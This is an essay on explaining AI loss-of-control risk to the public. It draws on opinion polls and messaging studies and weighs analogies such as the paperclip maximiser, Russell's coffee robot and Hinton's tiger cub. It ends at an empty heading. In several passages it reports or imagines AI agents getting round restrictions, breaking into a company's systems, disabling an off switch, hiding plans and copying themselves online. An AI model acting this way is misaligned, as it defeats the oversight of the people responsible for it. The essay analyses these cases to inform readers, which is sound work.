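Persuading or mobilising people is acceptable if they know that is the aim. A leaflet called "How AI works" that leaves out every result favourable to the developers misleads its readers, even if every sentence is true.

Persuading people doesn't necessarily mobilise them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't make AI a priority. That leaves about 2 in 27 of those who thought extinction likely, or roughly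 7 percent given rounding, who did make it a priority, hardly more than among voters in general. "Don't care" is too harsh, because someone can care about AI and put their rent first. But even if a campaigner convinced more voters that extinction was likely, few of them might act on it.

### What the polls ask

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February, 63 percent said so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), while 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent too slow. The share who said "too fast" was 71 percent in early May (YouGov, 2026) and 64 percent in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

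The February and October figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show whether the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September changed anyone's mind. In Pew's February poll, 16 percent of respondents said they were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the October poll chose one of the three speeds. Among people who chose a speed, Pew's figure rises to 75 percent. Opinion may have softened since February, or the difference between that figure and October's may come entirely from the answers each poll offered.

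Measuring a trend in opinion requires the same pollster to repeat the same question. Pew Research Center (2026) did this from 2021 to June 2026, asking whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who felt more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52 percent the following summer. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in every survey since.

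The answers a poll offers matter just as much when it asks whether AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 percent said it does more harm, and 52 percent chose the option that it does equal amounts of both. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports no such middle group, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A journalist could quote either 39 or 53 percent as "the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good".

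Many young adults are worried about AI. Gallup found that 47 percent of adults under 30 think it does more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. More of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI slowed down (47 percent) than stopped until someone can evaluate the systems' safety (30 percent). Concern is common in both parties, but more so among Democrats, about three quarters of whom said "too fast" in the October poll, compared with about half of Republicans.

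### Control in the polls

Far fewer poll questions mention control. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 8 in 10 Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

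When pollsters make people choose between dangers, though, loss of control usually comes second. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worry more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but even more worry that people will use it to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) found that voters who have to choose also lean towards worrying about economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

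Small changes in wording matter a great deal here. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI *could* threaten human survival, while in Jain's, 27 percent thought extinction *likely*. These answers are compatible, because it makes sense to be concerned about something that has a 5 percent chance of happening. (The two polls also covered different groups, and Jain's came before the summer's incidents.) Headlines tend to lose the distinction. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, but people can believe those warnings without being terrified.

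"Control" also means different things to different people. The Foundation for American Innovation uses it to mean workers' say over what they do and produce, and businesses' ownership of their data. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brings up *The Terminator* and says he can't do anything to control where AI goes. If he told a pollster that human control was very important, he could be thinking of his livelihood, killer robots or his own lack of influence.

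None of these questions covers why control might be hard. Someone who thinks the government only needs an off switch would call human control very important, and so would someone who knows how a system can learn the wrong goal in training. Familiarity with AI doesn't distinguish them either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72 percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, and Gallup found that 70 percent call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. But a person can use a chatbot every day without learning anything about how its developers trained it.

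The polls show widespread unease and strong support for human control, but they don't measure what readers understand. Writers can learn this better by asking a few readers, before writing, why a company might find it difficult to fix a misbehaving AI system. The answers "they don't care" and "it's too clever" are about the company's motives and the AI's power. Someone who says the company might not know what the system has learned already has part of the explanation.

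### Common starting beliefs

Four beliefs come up again and again when people hear that AI is hard to control:

- It only follows its program.
- Someone can always unplug it.
- It is science fiction.
- AI companies say this to sell their products.

Each of these beliefs is partly true. A model does run on a program, although nobody wrote its behaviour into that program, and unplugging a system does sometimes work. Films have shaped how people imagine the danger, and companies do profit from seeming to have built something powerful. People are more likely to listen to the rest of an explanation if it first acknowledges what they have right.

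It is harder to say how common these beliefs are. The most detailed evidence is from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked 1,101 Americans on a survey website whether they agreed and why, then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed:

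| Reason for disagreeing in 2023 | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Some people gave more than one reason. Since 7.9 percent said both that other problems matter more and that AI is not a threat yet, about half of those who disagreed gave at least one of these two reasons. At most 17 percent said that AI would stay under control, lacked the ability or a body, or belonged in science fiction. Explainers like to answer this smaller group. About 30 people said that AI would stay under control. One wrote that it "will only do as programed", and another asked why nobody could just shut the computer off.

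People volunteered these reasons, so the table probably understates how many held each belief. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more urgent may also assume that AI has an off switch, but not mention it. The sample was young (half of those who disagreed were 30 or under), and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match the population. Rethink Priorities also warns that people don't always know their real reasons. Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war, so some might have accepted a plainer statement about the risk.

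The answers are also three years old. In 2023, one person doubted AI because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably, and another thought AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". AI agents have since broken into a company's computers. "Not yet" is still a reasonable response to concerns about permanent escape, but no longer to concerns about every failure of control.

The belief that companies talk about danger to sell products doesn't appear among the themes. It may have become more common as companies issued more of the warnings, but Rethink Priorities' survey can't show whether it has.

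An explanation that opens by saying AI isn't like *The Terminator* may therefore answer an objection that few readers have. More of them may want to know why they should think about this now, when there is a war on or their town is flooding. One good answer is that they don't have to rank AI above other problems. AI can be hard to control, and that difficulty can be worth preparing for, even if climate change matters more.

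### Two pictures among experts

People who work on AI also start from different assumptions. In the survey of 111 experts described earlier, Field found that answers clustered around two views of AI, as a "controllable tool" or as an "uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AI to have no goals of its own also tended to think we can always turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who thought advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation tended to say researchers should worry about catastrophe.

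These clusters of answers don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

Only 21 percent of the experts had a good or fair knowledge of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the argument about shutdown. Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments, not because they have rejected them. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems more capable than the people checking them. Among experts who knew the term, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

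That seemingly large difference is based on few people. Only 23 percent of the experts, about 25 people, knew the term, and 15 percent of them is about four. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme on AI.

Field also tried to change the experts' minds. Each read one of four short texts, among them a dramatic scenario of the near future, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, and an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Their opinions barely changed, and Field takes this as a sign that both pictures are robust. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

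The distinction between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent is useful to an explainer even if the numbers are weak. To a reader who thinks of AI as a tool, "it may resist being switched off" makes little sense, so that reader first needs to know what an AI agent does. A reader who already thinks of AI as an agent may instead need to hear that many ordinary ways of limiting an agent still work.

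### Present harms or loss of control first?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting an explanation with harms that people already see, such as lost jobs, rather than going straight to loss of control. The paper openly aims to mobilise the public to demand regulation. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk.

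In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

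The existential risk theme came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract ranks it last "across all demographics".

This kind of test can only rank messages against one another, so one theme would have come last whether the 18 messages would have moved many people to act or nobody. The researchers also measured what people said would motivate them, not what they did. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, which casts some doubt on the claim that jobs mobilise best. With only three messages per theme, one poor message can also lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

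Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. This explanation is plausible, but they concede they have no direct experimental evidence that it accounts for reactions to AI. They also hope that public anger about present harms will lead to general safeguards, such as independent audits, which would help against catastrophic risks too. They admit that the anger could instead lead only to age limits on chatbots.

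Anyone who wants to inform people should be careful about using this advice. A story about lost jobs may get readers to sign a petition, but it won't teach them why AI is hard to control, because a system can take someone's job while doing exactly what its owner intended. A campaigner who talks about children's safety mainly to win support for rules to prevent human extinction should also tell people about that goal.

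Critics of talk about catastrophe worry instead that it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, disinformation or jobs. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe in any case.

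This is good evidence that an article about loss of control won't make its readers indifferent to biased hiring software. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because talk of catastrophe could still crowd other AI problems out of legislation, even if individuals keep worrying about them. A parliamentary committee may have time for only one AI bill, and an experiment with headlines can't show which subject it would choose.

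The Zurich and Seismic results are compatible, because headlines about catastrophe can raise concern and still give people less reason to act than a threat to their jobs. But neither study measured understanding, and the theme that did badly in the Seismic test was existential risk, which is narrower than loss of control. An agent that gets round its restrictions and breaks into another company is both a present harm and a failure of control, so an explanation meant to inform people can use such an example without having to choose between the two.

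### Whom people trust

People don't trust AI companies much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Gallup found that 27 percent trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30 the figure fell from 30 to 20 percent.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how it develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the first three places, and AI companies came fourth. This is only indirect evidence about who would explain AI well to the public, since someone can want a regulator to make the decision and still find its explanations unreadable.

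The best messenger also depends on the audience. Field's experts rated Russell's excerpt most favourably of the four texts, though the differences were not statistically significant. Field also cites earlier interviews in which machine-learning researchers preferred material by other machine-learning researchers. For the general public, Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research since the 1940s, which found that voters took their lead from respected people in their own communities. A union official or a science teacher who understands the argument may therefore be a better messenger than a famous professor, but none of these studies tested that for AI.

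If the Politico poll is right, people distrust AI leaders, but most still believe the leaders' warnings. These attitudes are compatible, because someone who thinks a company is reckless will readily believe that it has built something dangerous.

Others draw the opposite conclusion and suspect that executives sound alarmed because it benefits their companies. An executive who says a product could end civilisation is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Strict rules might also suit a large company if its smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The motive exists, but alarm can also hurt a company, which may lose customers during a pause or face laws it doesn't like. More importantly, a motive is a reason to give the executive's word less weight, not to believe the opposite. Executives who call the danger exaggerated have products to sell as well, and campaign groups may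 attract more donations when people are frightened.

Another quotation from a chief executive is unlikely to change sceptical readers' minds. Evidence that outsiders have examined, or a speaker with less to gain, would be better. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* mentions a researcher who publicly quit Anthropic in September over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His resignation makes a sales motive less likely, though he could still be wrong.

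Sometimes only a company knows the facts, and the explainer has to quote it. The explainer can then warn readers of the company's commercial interest in the same sentence, as in "Amodei, whose company sells AI, says that development should slow down".

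## Choosing an argument or an analogy

Once explainers know what their readers believe, they can work out which of the five statements those readers are missing. Someone who thinks software only follows its program needs to hear that developers train AI. Someone who asks why nobody just unplugs AI needs to hear why a system could have a reason to avoid being unplugged. Comparing AI to a tiger cub might frighten both readers, but it wouldn't explain either of these points.

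An explanation works best when the writer first states the claim in one plain sentence that a reader could repeat, and then looks for a comparison or thought experiment that makes it easier to grasp. The writer should also tell the reader where the comparison stops fitting.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* uses cigarettes to show how an argument by analogy works. Cigarettes may do more harm than good, and governments regulate them. AI may also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. This argument works only if AI shares the features that make it sensible to regulate cigarettes. No two things match in every way, and many differences, such as the fact that cigarettes are smoked, don't affect the argument. One relevant difference is that strict rules on cigarettes deprive society of very little, while strict rules on AI could delay new medicines.

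A quick way to test an analogy is to swap in another of the same kind. A golden retriever puppy, like a tiger cub, is a young animal that will grow stronger. If replacing the cub with the puppy reverses the conclusion, the conclusion came from the choice of animal.

| Device | Statement it supports | What it gets right | False belief it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grown, not crafted" (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Developers train these systems | Nobody wrote the behaviour as rules | Developers have little influence on the result |
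| Evolution and contraception | Developers cannot fully check what a system has learned to pursue | Selecting for a result can instil aims that merely went along with it | Training is as blunt as evolution |
| King Midas and the genie (Wiener, Russell) | None exactly, since the fault is in the request | People can ask for something they don't want | Better wording would solve the problem |
| The paperclip maximiser (Bostrom) | A capable system can have reasons to avoid correction | Intelligence does not guarantee a sensible goal | The machine is too stupid to understand us |
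| The robot that fetches coffee (Russell) | A capable system can have reasons to avoid correction | It needs no fear of death | Every machine will fight its off switch |
| Humans and gorillas (Russell) | None on its own | Human power over other species comes largely from intelligence | Anything smarter automatically takes over |
| The tiger cub (Hinton) | Developers cannot fully check what a system has learned to pursue | Good behaviour in a weak system is limited evidence about a strong one | AI has a wild nature that will come out |
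| A far stronger chess opponent | None on its own | You can expect to lose without knowing how | People and AI start with equal pieces |
| The nuclear chain reaction | AI does a growing share of AI research | Feedback can behave very differently on either side of a threshold | AI is known to be able to cross it |

None of the nine explains why companies and states find it hard to stop. A concert where everyone is standing comes closer. If everybody sat down, they would all see just as well, but anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company often can't tell whether a rival is still training, whereas concertgoers can see who is still standing.

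### Grown, or evolved

Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a chapter titled "Grown, Not Crafted." Their online *Resources for Chapter 2* adds that AIs are still code running on computers, although they are very unlike software that somebody wrote by hand. People who repeat the phrase can easily leave out this qualification, and readers may then picture something alive.

Describing AI as "grown, not crafted" explains where its behaviour comes from, but writers need a separate argument to show that it is dangerous. Lawfare, in its account of the book, lists this way of making AI among the core sources of danger. But farmers rear sheepdogs without being able to explain how a sheepdog's brain works, and this doesn't make sheepdogs dangerous.

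Critics object that saying developers don't write an AI's behaviour makes them sound helpless. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it in later versions. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the question, but they are right that developers can inspect behaviour and retrain it. A fair version would be "Developers train the behaviour and can retrain it, but they don't write it."

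People compare training with evolution to show how training can go wrong. Evolution favoured genes that led to more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and can use contraception to avoid having children. Similarly, training that rewards a result may produce a system that pursues something else that accompanied that result during training. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that nobody could easily have predicted ice cream or peacocks' tails from natural selection.

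Barnett and his co-authors reply that evolution can act on a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. With about one bit for every 17,000 connections, evolution can't have set them individually. Training, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a model directly. They think this is closer to how a person learns during life, and argue that a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too.

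This is a good objection to inferring AI's future from human evolution. It doesn't apply to the video-game agent that learned to run to the right and ignore the coin, because the researchers had adjusted that agent's own weights. Someone explaining the problem can leave evolution out and describe the coin experiment instead, which also takes less time.

### Midas, the genie and the paperclips

Russell's TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017) uses King Midas to illustrate a badly chosen objective. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and this included his food, drink and relatives. Wiener used several such stories in 1960. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a machine kills his son. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to search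 his master's library for the charm that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. The apprentice is therefore better than Midas for explaining the problem of stopping a machine.

The genie is a poor choice because readers could take it to mean that AI will take our wishes too literally, hate us or refuse to be recalled. Wiener listed the tale of the fisherman and the genie among stories about literal-minded magic, but the genie in that tale is malicious and wants to kill the man who frees him. In a 1949 text quoted by Vice, Wiener used a genie that "will not willingly go back in the bottle" to make a point about machines that learn and could defy us.

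The Midas story also doesn't fit cases where a system learns the wrong goal even though its developers scored it correctly, because Midas got exactly what he asked for and his mistake was the wish itself. For explaining scores, a better but less familiar example is Wiener's imagined machine that learns to fight wars by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

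Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the best known of these thought experiments. In 2003, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent robot that has the seemingly harmless goal of making paperclips and eventually turns the whole world into a paperclip factory (Quanta Magazine, 2020). His point was that an intelligent system doesn't necessarily have good goals. It could be extremely good at pursuing a worthless goal and resist any attempt to change it.

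In Quanta's version, as in many retellings, somebody programs the goal into the robot, so many readers come away thinking that the robot took a careless order literally. Anyone who has used a current chatbot will find it hard to believe that a robot clever enough to conquer the world could be too stupid to see that nobody wanted it to.

Toby Ord answers this objection in his book *The Precipice*, in pages that the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces. The system he describes does work out that people want something different, which is why it would hide its plans from them. Ord says researchers don't know how to build a system that responds to the mismatch by changing its goal instead of its tactics. Prasad and colleagues' data-analysis agents did something similar on a tiny scale when they recognised the problem with a shortcut but used the shortcut anyway.

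Readers often propose limiting the order to a million paperclips. Bostrom later answered that the system might have miscounted. If it calculates a 99 percent probability that it has made a million, a recount could raise that to 99.9 percent, and another to 99.99 percent. A system that only maximizes this probability always has something left to gain, so it keeps using resources. But this argument holds only if the system will use any amount of resources for even the smallest gain. The limit does help with any system that stops when the job is good enough.

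A version for readers who know today's models has to separate understanding a goal from pursuing it:

> A company trains an AI agent to run its factories and scores it on how many paperclips they make. When asked what the company wants, the agent correctly answers "profit". But it keeps making paperclips nobody will buy, because making paperclips raised its score in training.

This version has two weaknesses. Developers score current models on many things at once, which makes such a narrow aim less likely. The story also doesn't explain how a factory agent could succeed in taking over the world. Quanta's modern example is YouTube, whose recommendation system was designed to maximise viewing time. The example is real and easy to believe, but YouTube's staff could change what the system maximised, so it doesn't show that a machine would resist correction.

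### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell's coffee robot supports the claim that a system can have reasons to avoid correction. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, as he puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In an article for BBVA OpenMind, he stresses that this has nothing to do with an instinct for self-preservation.

The way he tells it in the talk partly undoes this. He gives the robot an inner monologue in which it decides to defend itself, and jokes that it would taser the other customers in Starbucks. This gets a laugh in a lecture, but a reader may remember an angry robot. In writing, describing only what the robot does is safer.

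The story also leaves out the risk of resisting. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. To disable the switch, the robot has to open its own casing, which adds a 3 percent chance that it breaks something and fails anyway. It is then more likely to succeed if it leaves the switch alone. Resisting makes more sense when the task is long, interruption is likely, or preventing interruption is easy. None of these conditions holds for a simple errand, but all three may hold for an agent that works for weeks on a company's computers.

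Russell blamed this behavior on the practice of giving a machine one fixed objective, and did not think all machines must behave this way. He spent much of the talk on the alternative behind the off-switch game, a machine that is unsure what people want. When the host asked why engineers couldn't build in a rule that the machine always complies, Russell called it a terrible idea. He gave the example of a self-driving car taking a five-year-old to school, where nobody would want the child to be able to switch it off on the road. An article that uses the coffee robot should mention that Russell, who made it famous, was proposing a solution.

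### Gorillas, tiger cubs and chess

In his "gorilla problem", Russell points out that the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, whose decisions now determine whether gorillas survive. He asks whether producing humans was a good idea from the gorillas' point of view. Ord makes the same comparison with chimpanzees.

Russell and Ord both immediately say that the comparison isn't enough. Russell says it leaves a "queasy feeling" and that the problem needs to be specified more precisely. Ord writes that losing our position as the most intelligent beings might not be much cause for concern on its own, because there are many ways we might hope to keep control. The comparison works as an opening because it gives readers a reason to care, but it doesn't support any of the five statements without further argument.

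The gorilla analogy also has an obvious weakness, since gorillas never designed, trained or tested humans. Some critics also doubt that intelligence leads to power. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is the claim that a superintelligent system would become powerful enough to kill everyone. The article accepts that AI will give people new abilities but argues that the book greatly underestimates how easily people will stay in control.

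In an April 2025 interview, Hinton compared us to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up (CBS News, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). He introduced the comparison as the best way to understand the situation "emotionally". He also put the chance that AI will take control at 10 to 20 percent, which he called a "wild guess" (Fortune, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

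Hinton's tiger cub analogy illustrates why good behaviour in a weak system is limited evidence about a strong one. But people know what cubs become because they have seen adult tigers, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. A tiger's instincts also come from evolution, and LeCun argues that AI, which didn't evolve, would have no such drive to dominate. Hinton later suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards people. Readers will react very differently depending on which of his analogies they meet first, although the evidence is the same.

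The chess comparison answers the question "How exactly would it beat us?" Chess ratings predict results from the difference D between two players' ratings. The weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1 point in 100 games. We can predict this without knowing which moves the stronger player will make.

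However, chess players start with equal pieces. If the stronger player started without a queen and both rooks, a competent amateur should win. People start with the power stations, the chips and the off switch, so the question is how long that head start would last. Russell opens his talk with a program that beat a champion at the board game Go, but he adds that the real world is much more complicated and much less visible than a board.

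Sceptical readers may hear the claim that an AI "would find a way" as an evasion. It helps to give one concrete route and call it an example, as Ord does with an AI that hides copies of itself online, takes over poorly protected computers and steals money. Ord notes that human hackers have already done all these things. If readers propose a fix that would block that route, the explainer can accept it and ask what would block a route nobody has thought of.

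### The chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. Starting from 100 splits, the number in each later round depends on k:

| k | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 259 | About 11,700 |

A small change in k separates a reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing on its own. This is hard to convey in other ways, and it is the main reason to use the comparison for AI that helps build better AI. The model of AI research described earlier also has a threshold, at r = 1.

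But the two thresholds differ in ways that can mislead readers in both directions. A chain reaction below its threshold dies out, while AI research below its threshold still makes AI more capable, only more and more slowly. A reader who learns that AI is below the threshold might therefore feel safer than the model justifies.

The more serious mistake is to assume that AI can cross the threshold because uranium can. In 1939, physicists measured an average of more than two neutrons released per split atom, so they knew that k could exceed 1 if few enough neutrons were wasted. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago tracked the neutron count as they built the first reactor layer by layer, and could predict roughly when the reaction would sustain itself. AI research has no comparable measurement, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace doesn't settle the value of r.

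The physicist Leo Szilard's position in 1934 is a better parallel. He had thought of the chain reaction and saw what it might do, but he didn't know of an element that would sustain one, and some of his early candidates failed. He turned out to be right about the danger, but at the time a newspaper could accurately have reported only that a chain reaction might be possible.

Turing was equally careful in 1950, when he likened a mind to a pile of uranium and an idea to a neutron. He suggested that in most minds an idea produces less than one further idea on average, while in a few it produces more than one. He asked whether a machine could be like those few minds, and left the question open.

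Readers also tend to associate chain reactions with bombs, but reactors run on them too, and a reactor goes slightly above the threshold whenever its operators raise the power. The operators can control the reaction because a small share of the neutrons, under 1 percent, emerge seconds or even minutes late. As long as the reaction needs those late neutrons to grow, it grows slowly enough for people to adjust it. The closest equivalents in AI research may be slow steps such as long training runs and the construction of chip factories. Nobody knows whether these would give people enough time to respond. A writer could say, "If advances in AI speed up further AI research enough, progress could keep accelerating, like a chain reaction, though nobody has shown that it will."

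### The case against analogies

Some critics would drop nearly all of these analogies. They accept that an analogy can help explain a new idea, but object to people using it as evidence. For example, the comparison with a tiger cub shows that a friendly system could later turn dangerous but not that this is likely, and readers may not notice the difference.

Barnett and his co-authors object that the main chapter on misalignment in Yudkowsky and Soares's book spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an invented company with an AI called Mink, but presents almost no empirical research. They also object to an online appendix in which Yudkowsky and Soares answer the idea that AI might improve slowly by comparing it to dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would hardly matter how fast dragons grew up, because the adults would roast you anyway. Dragons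 don't exist, so nobody can check whether raising them slowly would help. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work, but complains of examples that "don't quite make sense".

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses analogies more generally in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, which lists 55 for AI, including a brain, a black box, a slave and electricity. He thinks an analogy can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. He warns that choosing one analogy hides the alternatives, that an analogy can miss an important feature or suggest one that isn't there, and that it can keep people from understanding the technology on its own terms.

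"Black box" is an example of the second risk. Some advice for communicators recommends the term because it is catchy and reminds people of plane crashes. But an aircraft's black box is what investigators open to find out what happened, which is nearly the opposite of what the term means for AI. Maas adds that the term can hide the human decisions behind a system.

Analogies influence opinion, though perhaps less than their critics fear. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The first group recommended more policing and punishment, while the second gave more weight to public health-style measures. Most of the second group still favoured policing and punishment, though by a smaller majority than the first. The experiment was about crime, so it can't show how much comparing AI to a tiger cub changes what people think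 about AI.

Defenders of analogies reply that newcomers need a starting point. Most people already have a picture of AI, whether it is an ordinary tool or the Terminator, and an explanation without analogies leaves that picture in place. Some campaigners recommend accepting the Terminator comparison, since everyone already knows the idea of people losing control of something they built. The comparison does provide a starting point, but it also suggests that a dangerous AI would hate people and have a metal skeleton, and it supports none of the five statements.

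Arguing without comparisons is also very difficult. Barnett and his co-authors compare AI to a colleague who brings cookies to the office, to genetically enhanced people, and to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. The Microsoft example is useful because it suggests that people could keep partial control of a system for a long time, giving them a chance to correct mistakes. The comparison no longer fits if AI improves much faster than companies do.

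A sensible compromise is to use analogies to explain what a statement means and evidence to show how likely it is to be true. Two analogies that suggest different conclusions are often better than one. An explainer could also compare a trained AI to a sheepdog, because people shape the behaviour of both with rewards, and then point out that people have thousands of years of experience with dogs and very little with AI.

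### How short can an explanation be?

People who talk to the public about AI risk also disagree about length. One camp wants the shortest possible pitch in everyday words, and suspects that specialists use jargon partly to impress each other. *How to discuss AI Risks*, an advice page from the Center for AI Safety, reduces the core idea to two sentences, which say that many experts believe we will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and that there is a good chance we won't be able to control what they do. A four-sentence pitch used by campaigners goes further, saying that companies are spending hundreds of billions on machines smarter than us, that nobody understands how these machines work, that the machines have been caught lying and cheating, and that if this continues we will lose control of our future or die.

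The other camp thinks that shortening a text often removes the reasoning and leaves only the conclusion. Simple words don't help if each sentence still contains three new ideas. A shortened explanation can also keep the wrong part. If a poster explains general AI by showing a system that builds a chess program, readers may conclude that general AI means AI that makes chess programs. The forum post that reproduces Ord's pages argues that missing one piece of the problem can lead people to wildly different conclusions, and recommends that newcomers read all 13 pages, preferably on paper.

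Both camps have a point, but an explanation's length matters less than whether it includes the reason the claim is true. The greenhouse effect, for example, can be explained in three short sentences that let a reader follow how each step leads to the next. Sunlight passes easily through carbon dioxide. The warmed Earth gives off infrared radiation, which carbon dioxide partly blocks. The Earth therefore warms until as much energy escapes as arrives.

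The Center for AI Safety's two sentences contain no such steps. They report what experts believe and why it is worrying, but not why control would be hard, so they leave a reader's "Why not?" unanswered. The four-sentence pitch gives a reason but overstates it, since researchers understand a good deal about how models work, and much of the lying and cheating happened in tests. It also doesn't explain how "they cheat" leads to "we die", which is what most of the disagreement is about.

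Few people will read Ord's thirteen pages unless they are already interested. He also wrote them in 2020, when he could say that both sides expected human-level AI to be decades away. Someone who gives the pages to a friend today should mention that.

The rest of the Center for AI Safety's advice is mostly sound. The Center recommends listening before speaking, admitting uncertainty, leaving people with some hope, and starting from shared values, such as wanting products to work as intended. But it also suggests replacing "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control". Although this phrase is easier to understand, it merges alignment with control. "Making AI do what we intend" is just as plain and keeps the two ideas separate.

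Other guides point out that people will clip and quote any text, so each claim should make sense alone. Writers should therefore put the caveat in the same sentence as the claim. If a writer says "An AI agent cheated" and mentions two sentences later that it was a test, a quotation may leave out the test. Writing "In a test, an AI agent copied the answers" makes that less likely.

Simplifying is fine when the missing detail wouldn't change what readers conclude. "The Earth is round" is good enough for an argument with someone who thinks it is flat, even though the Earth bulges slightly at the equator. "Nobody understands AI" leaves out too much, because a reader who learns what researchers do understand may reach a different conclusion.

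### One hundred words without an analogy

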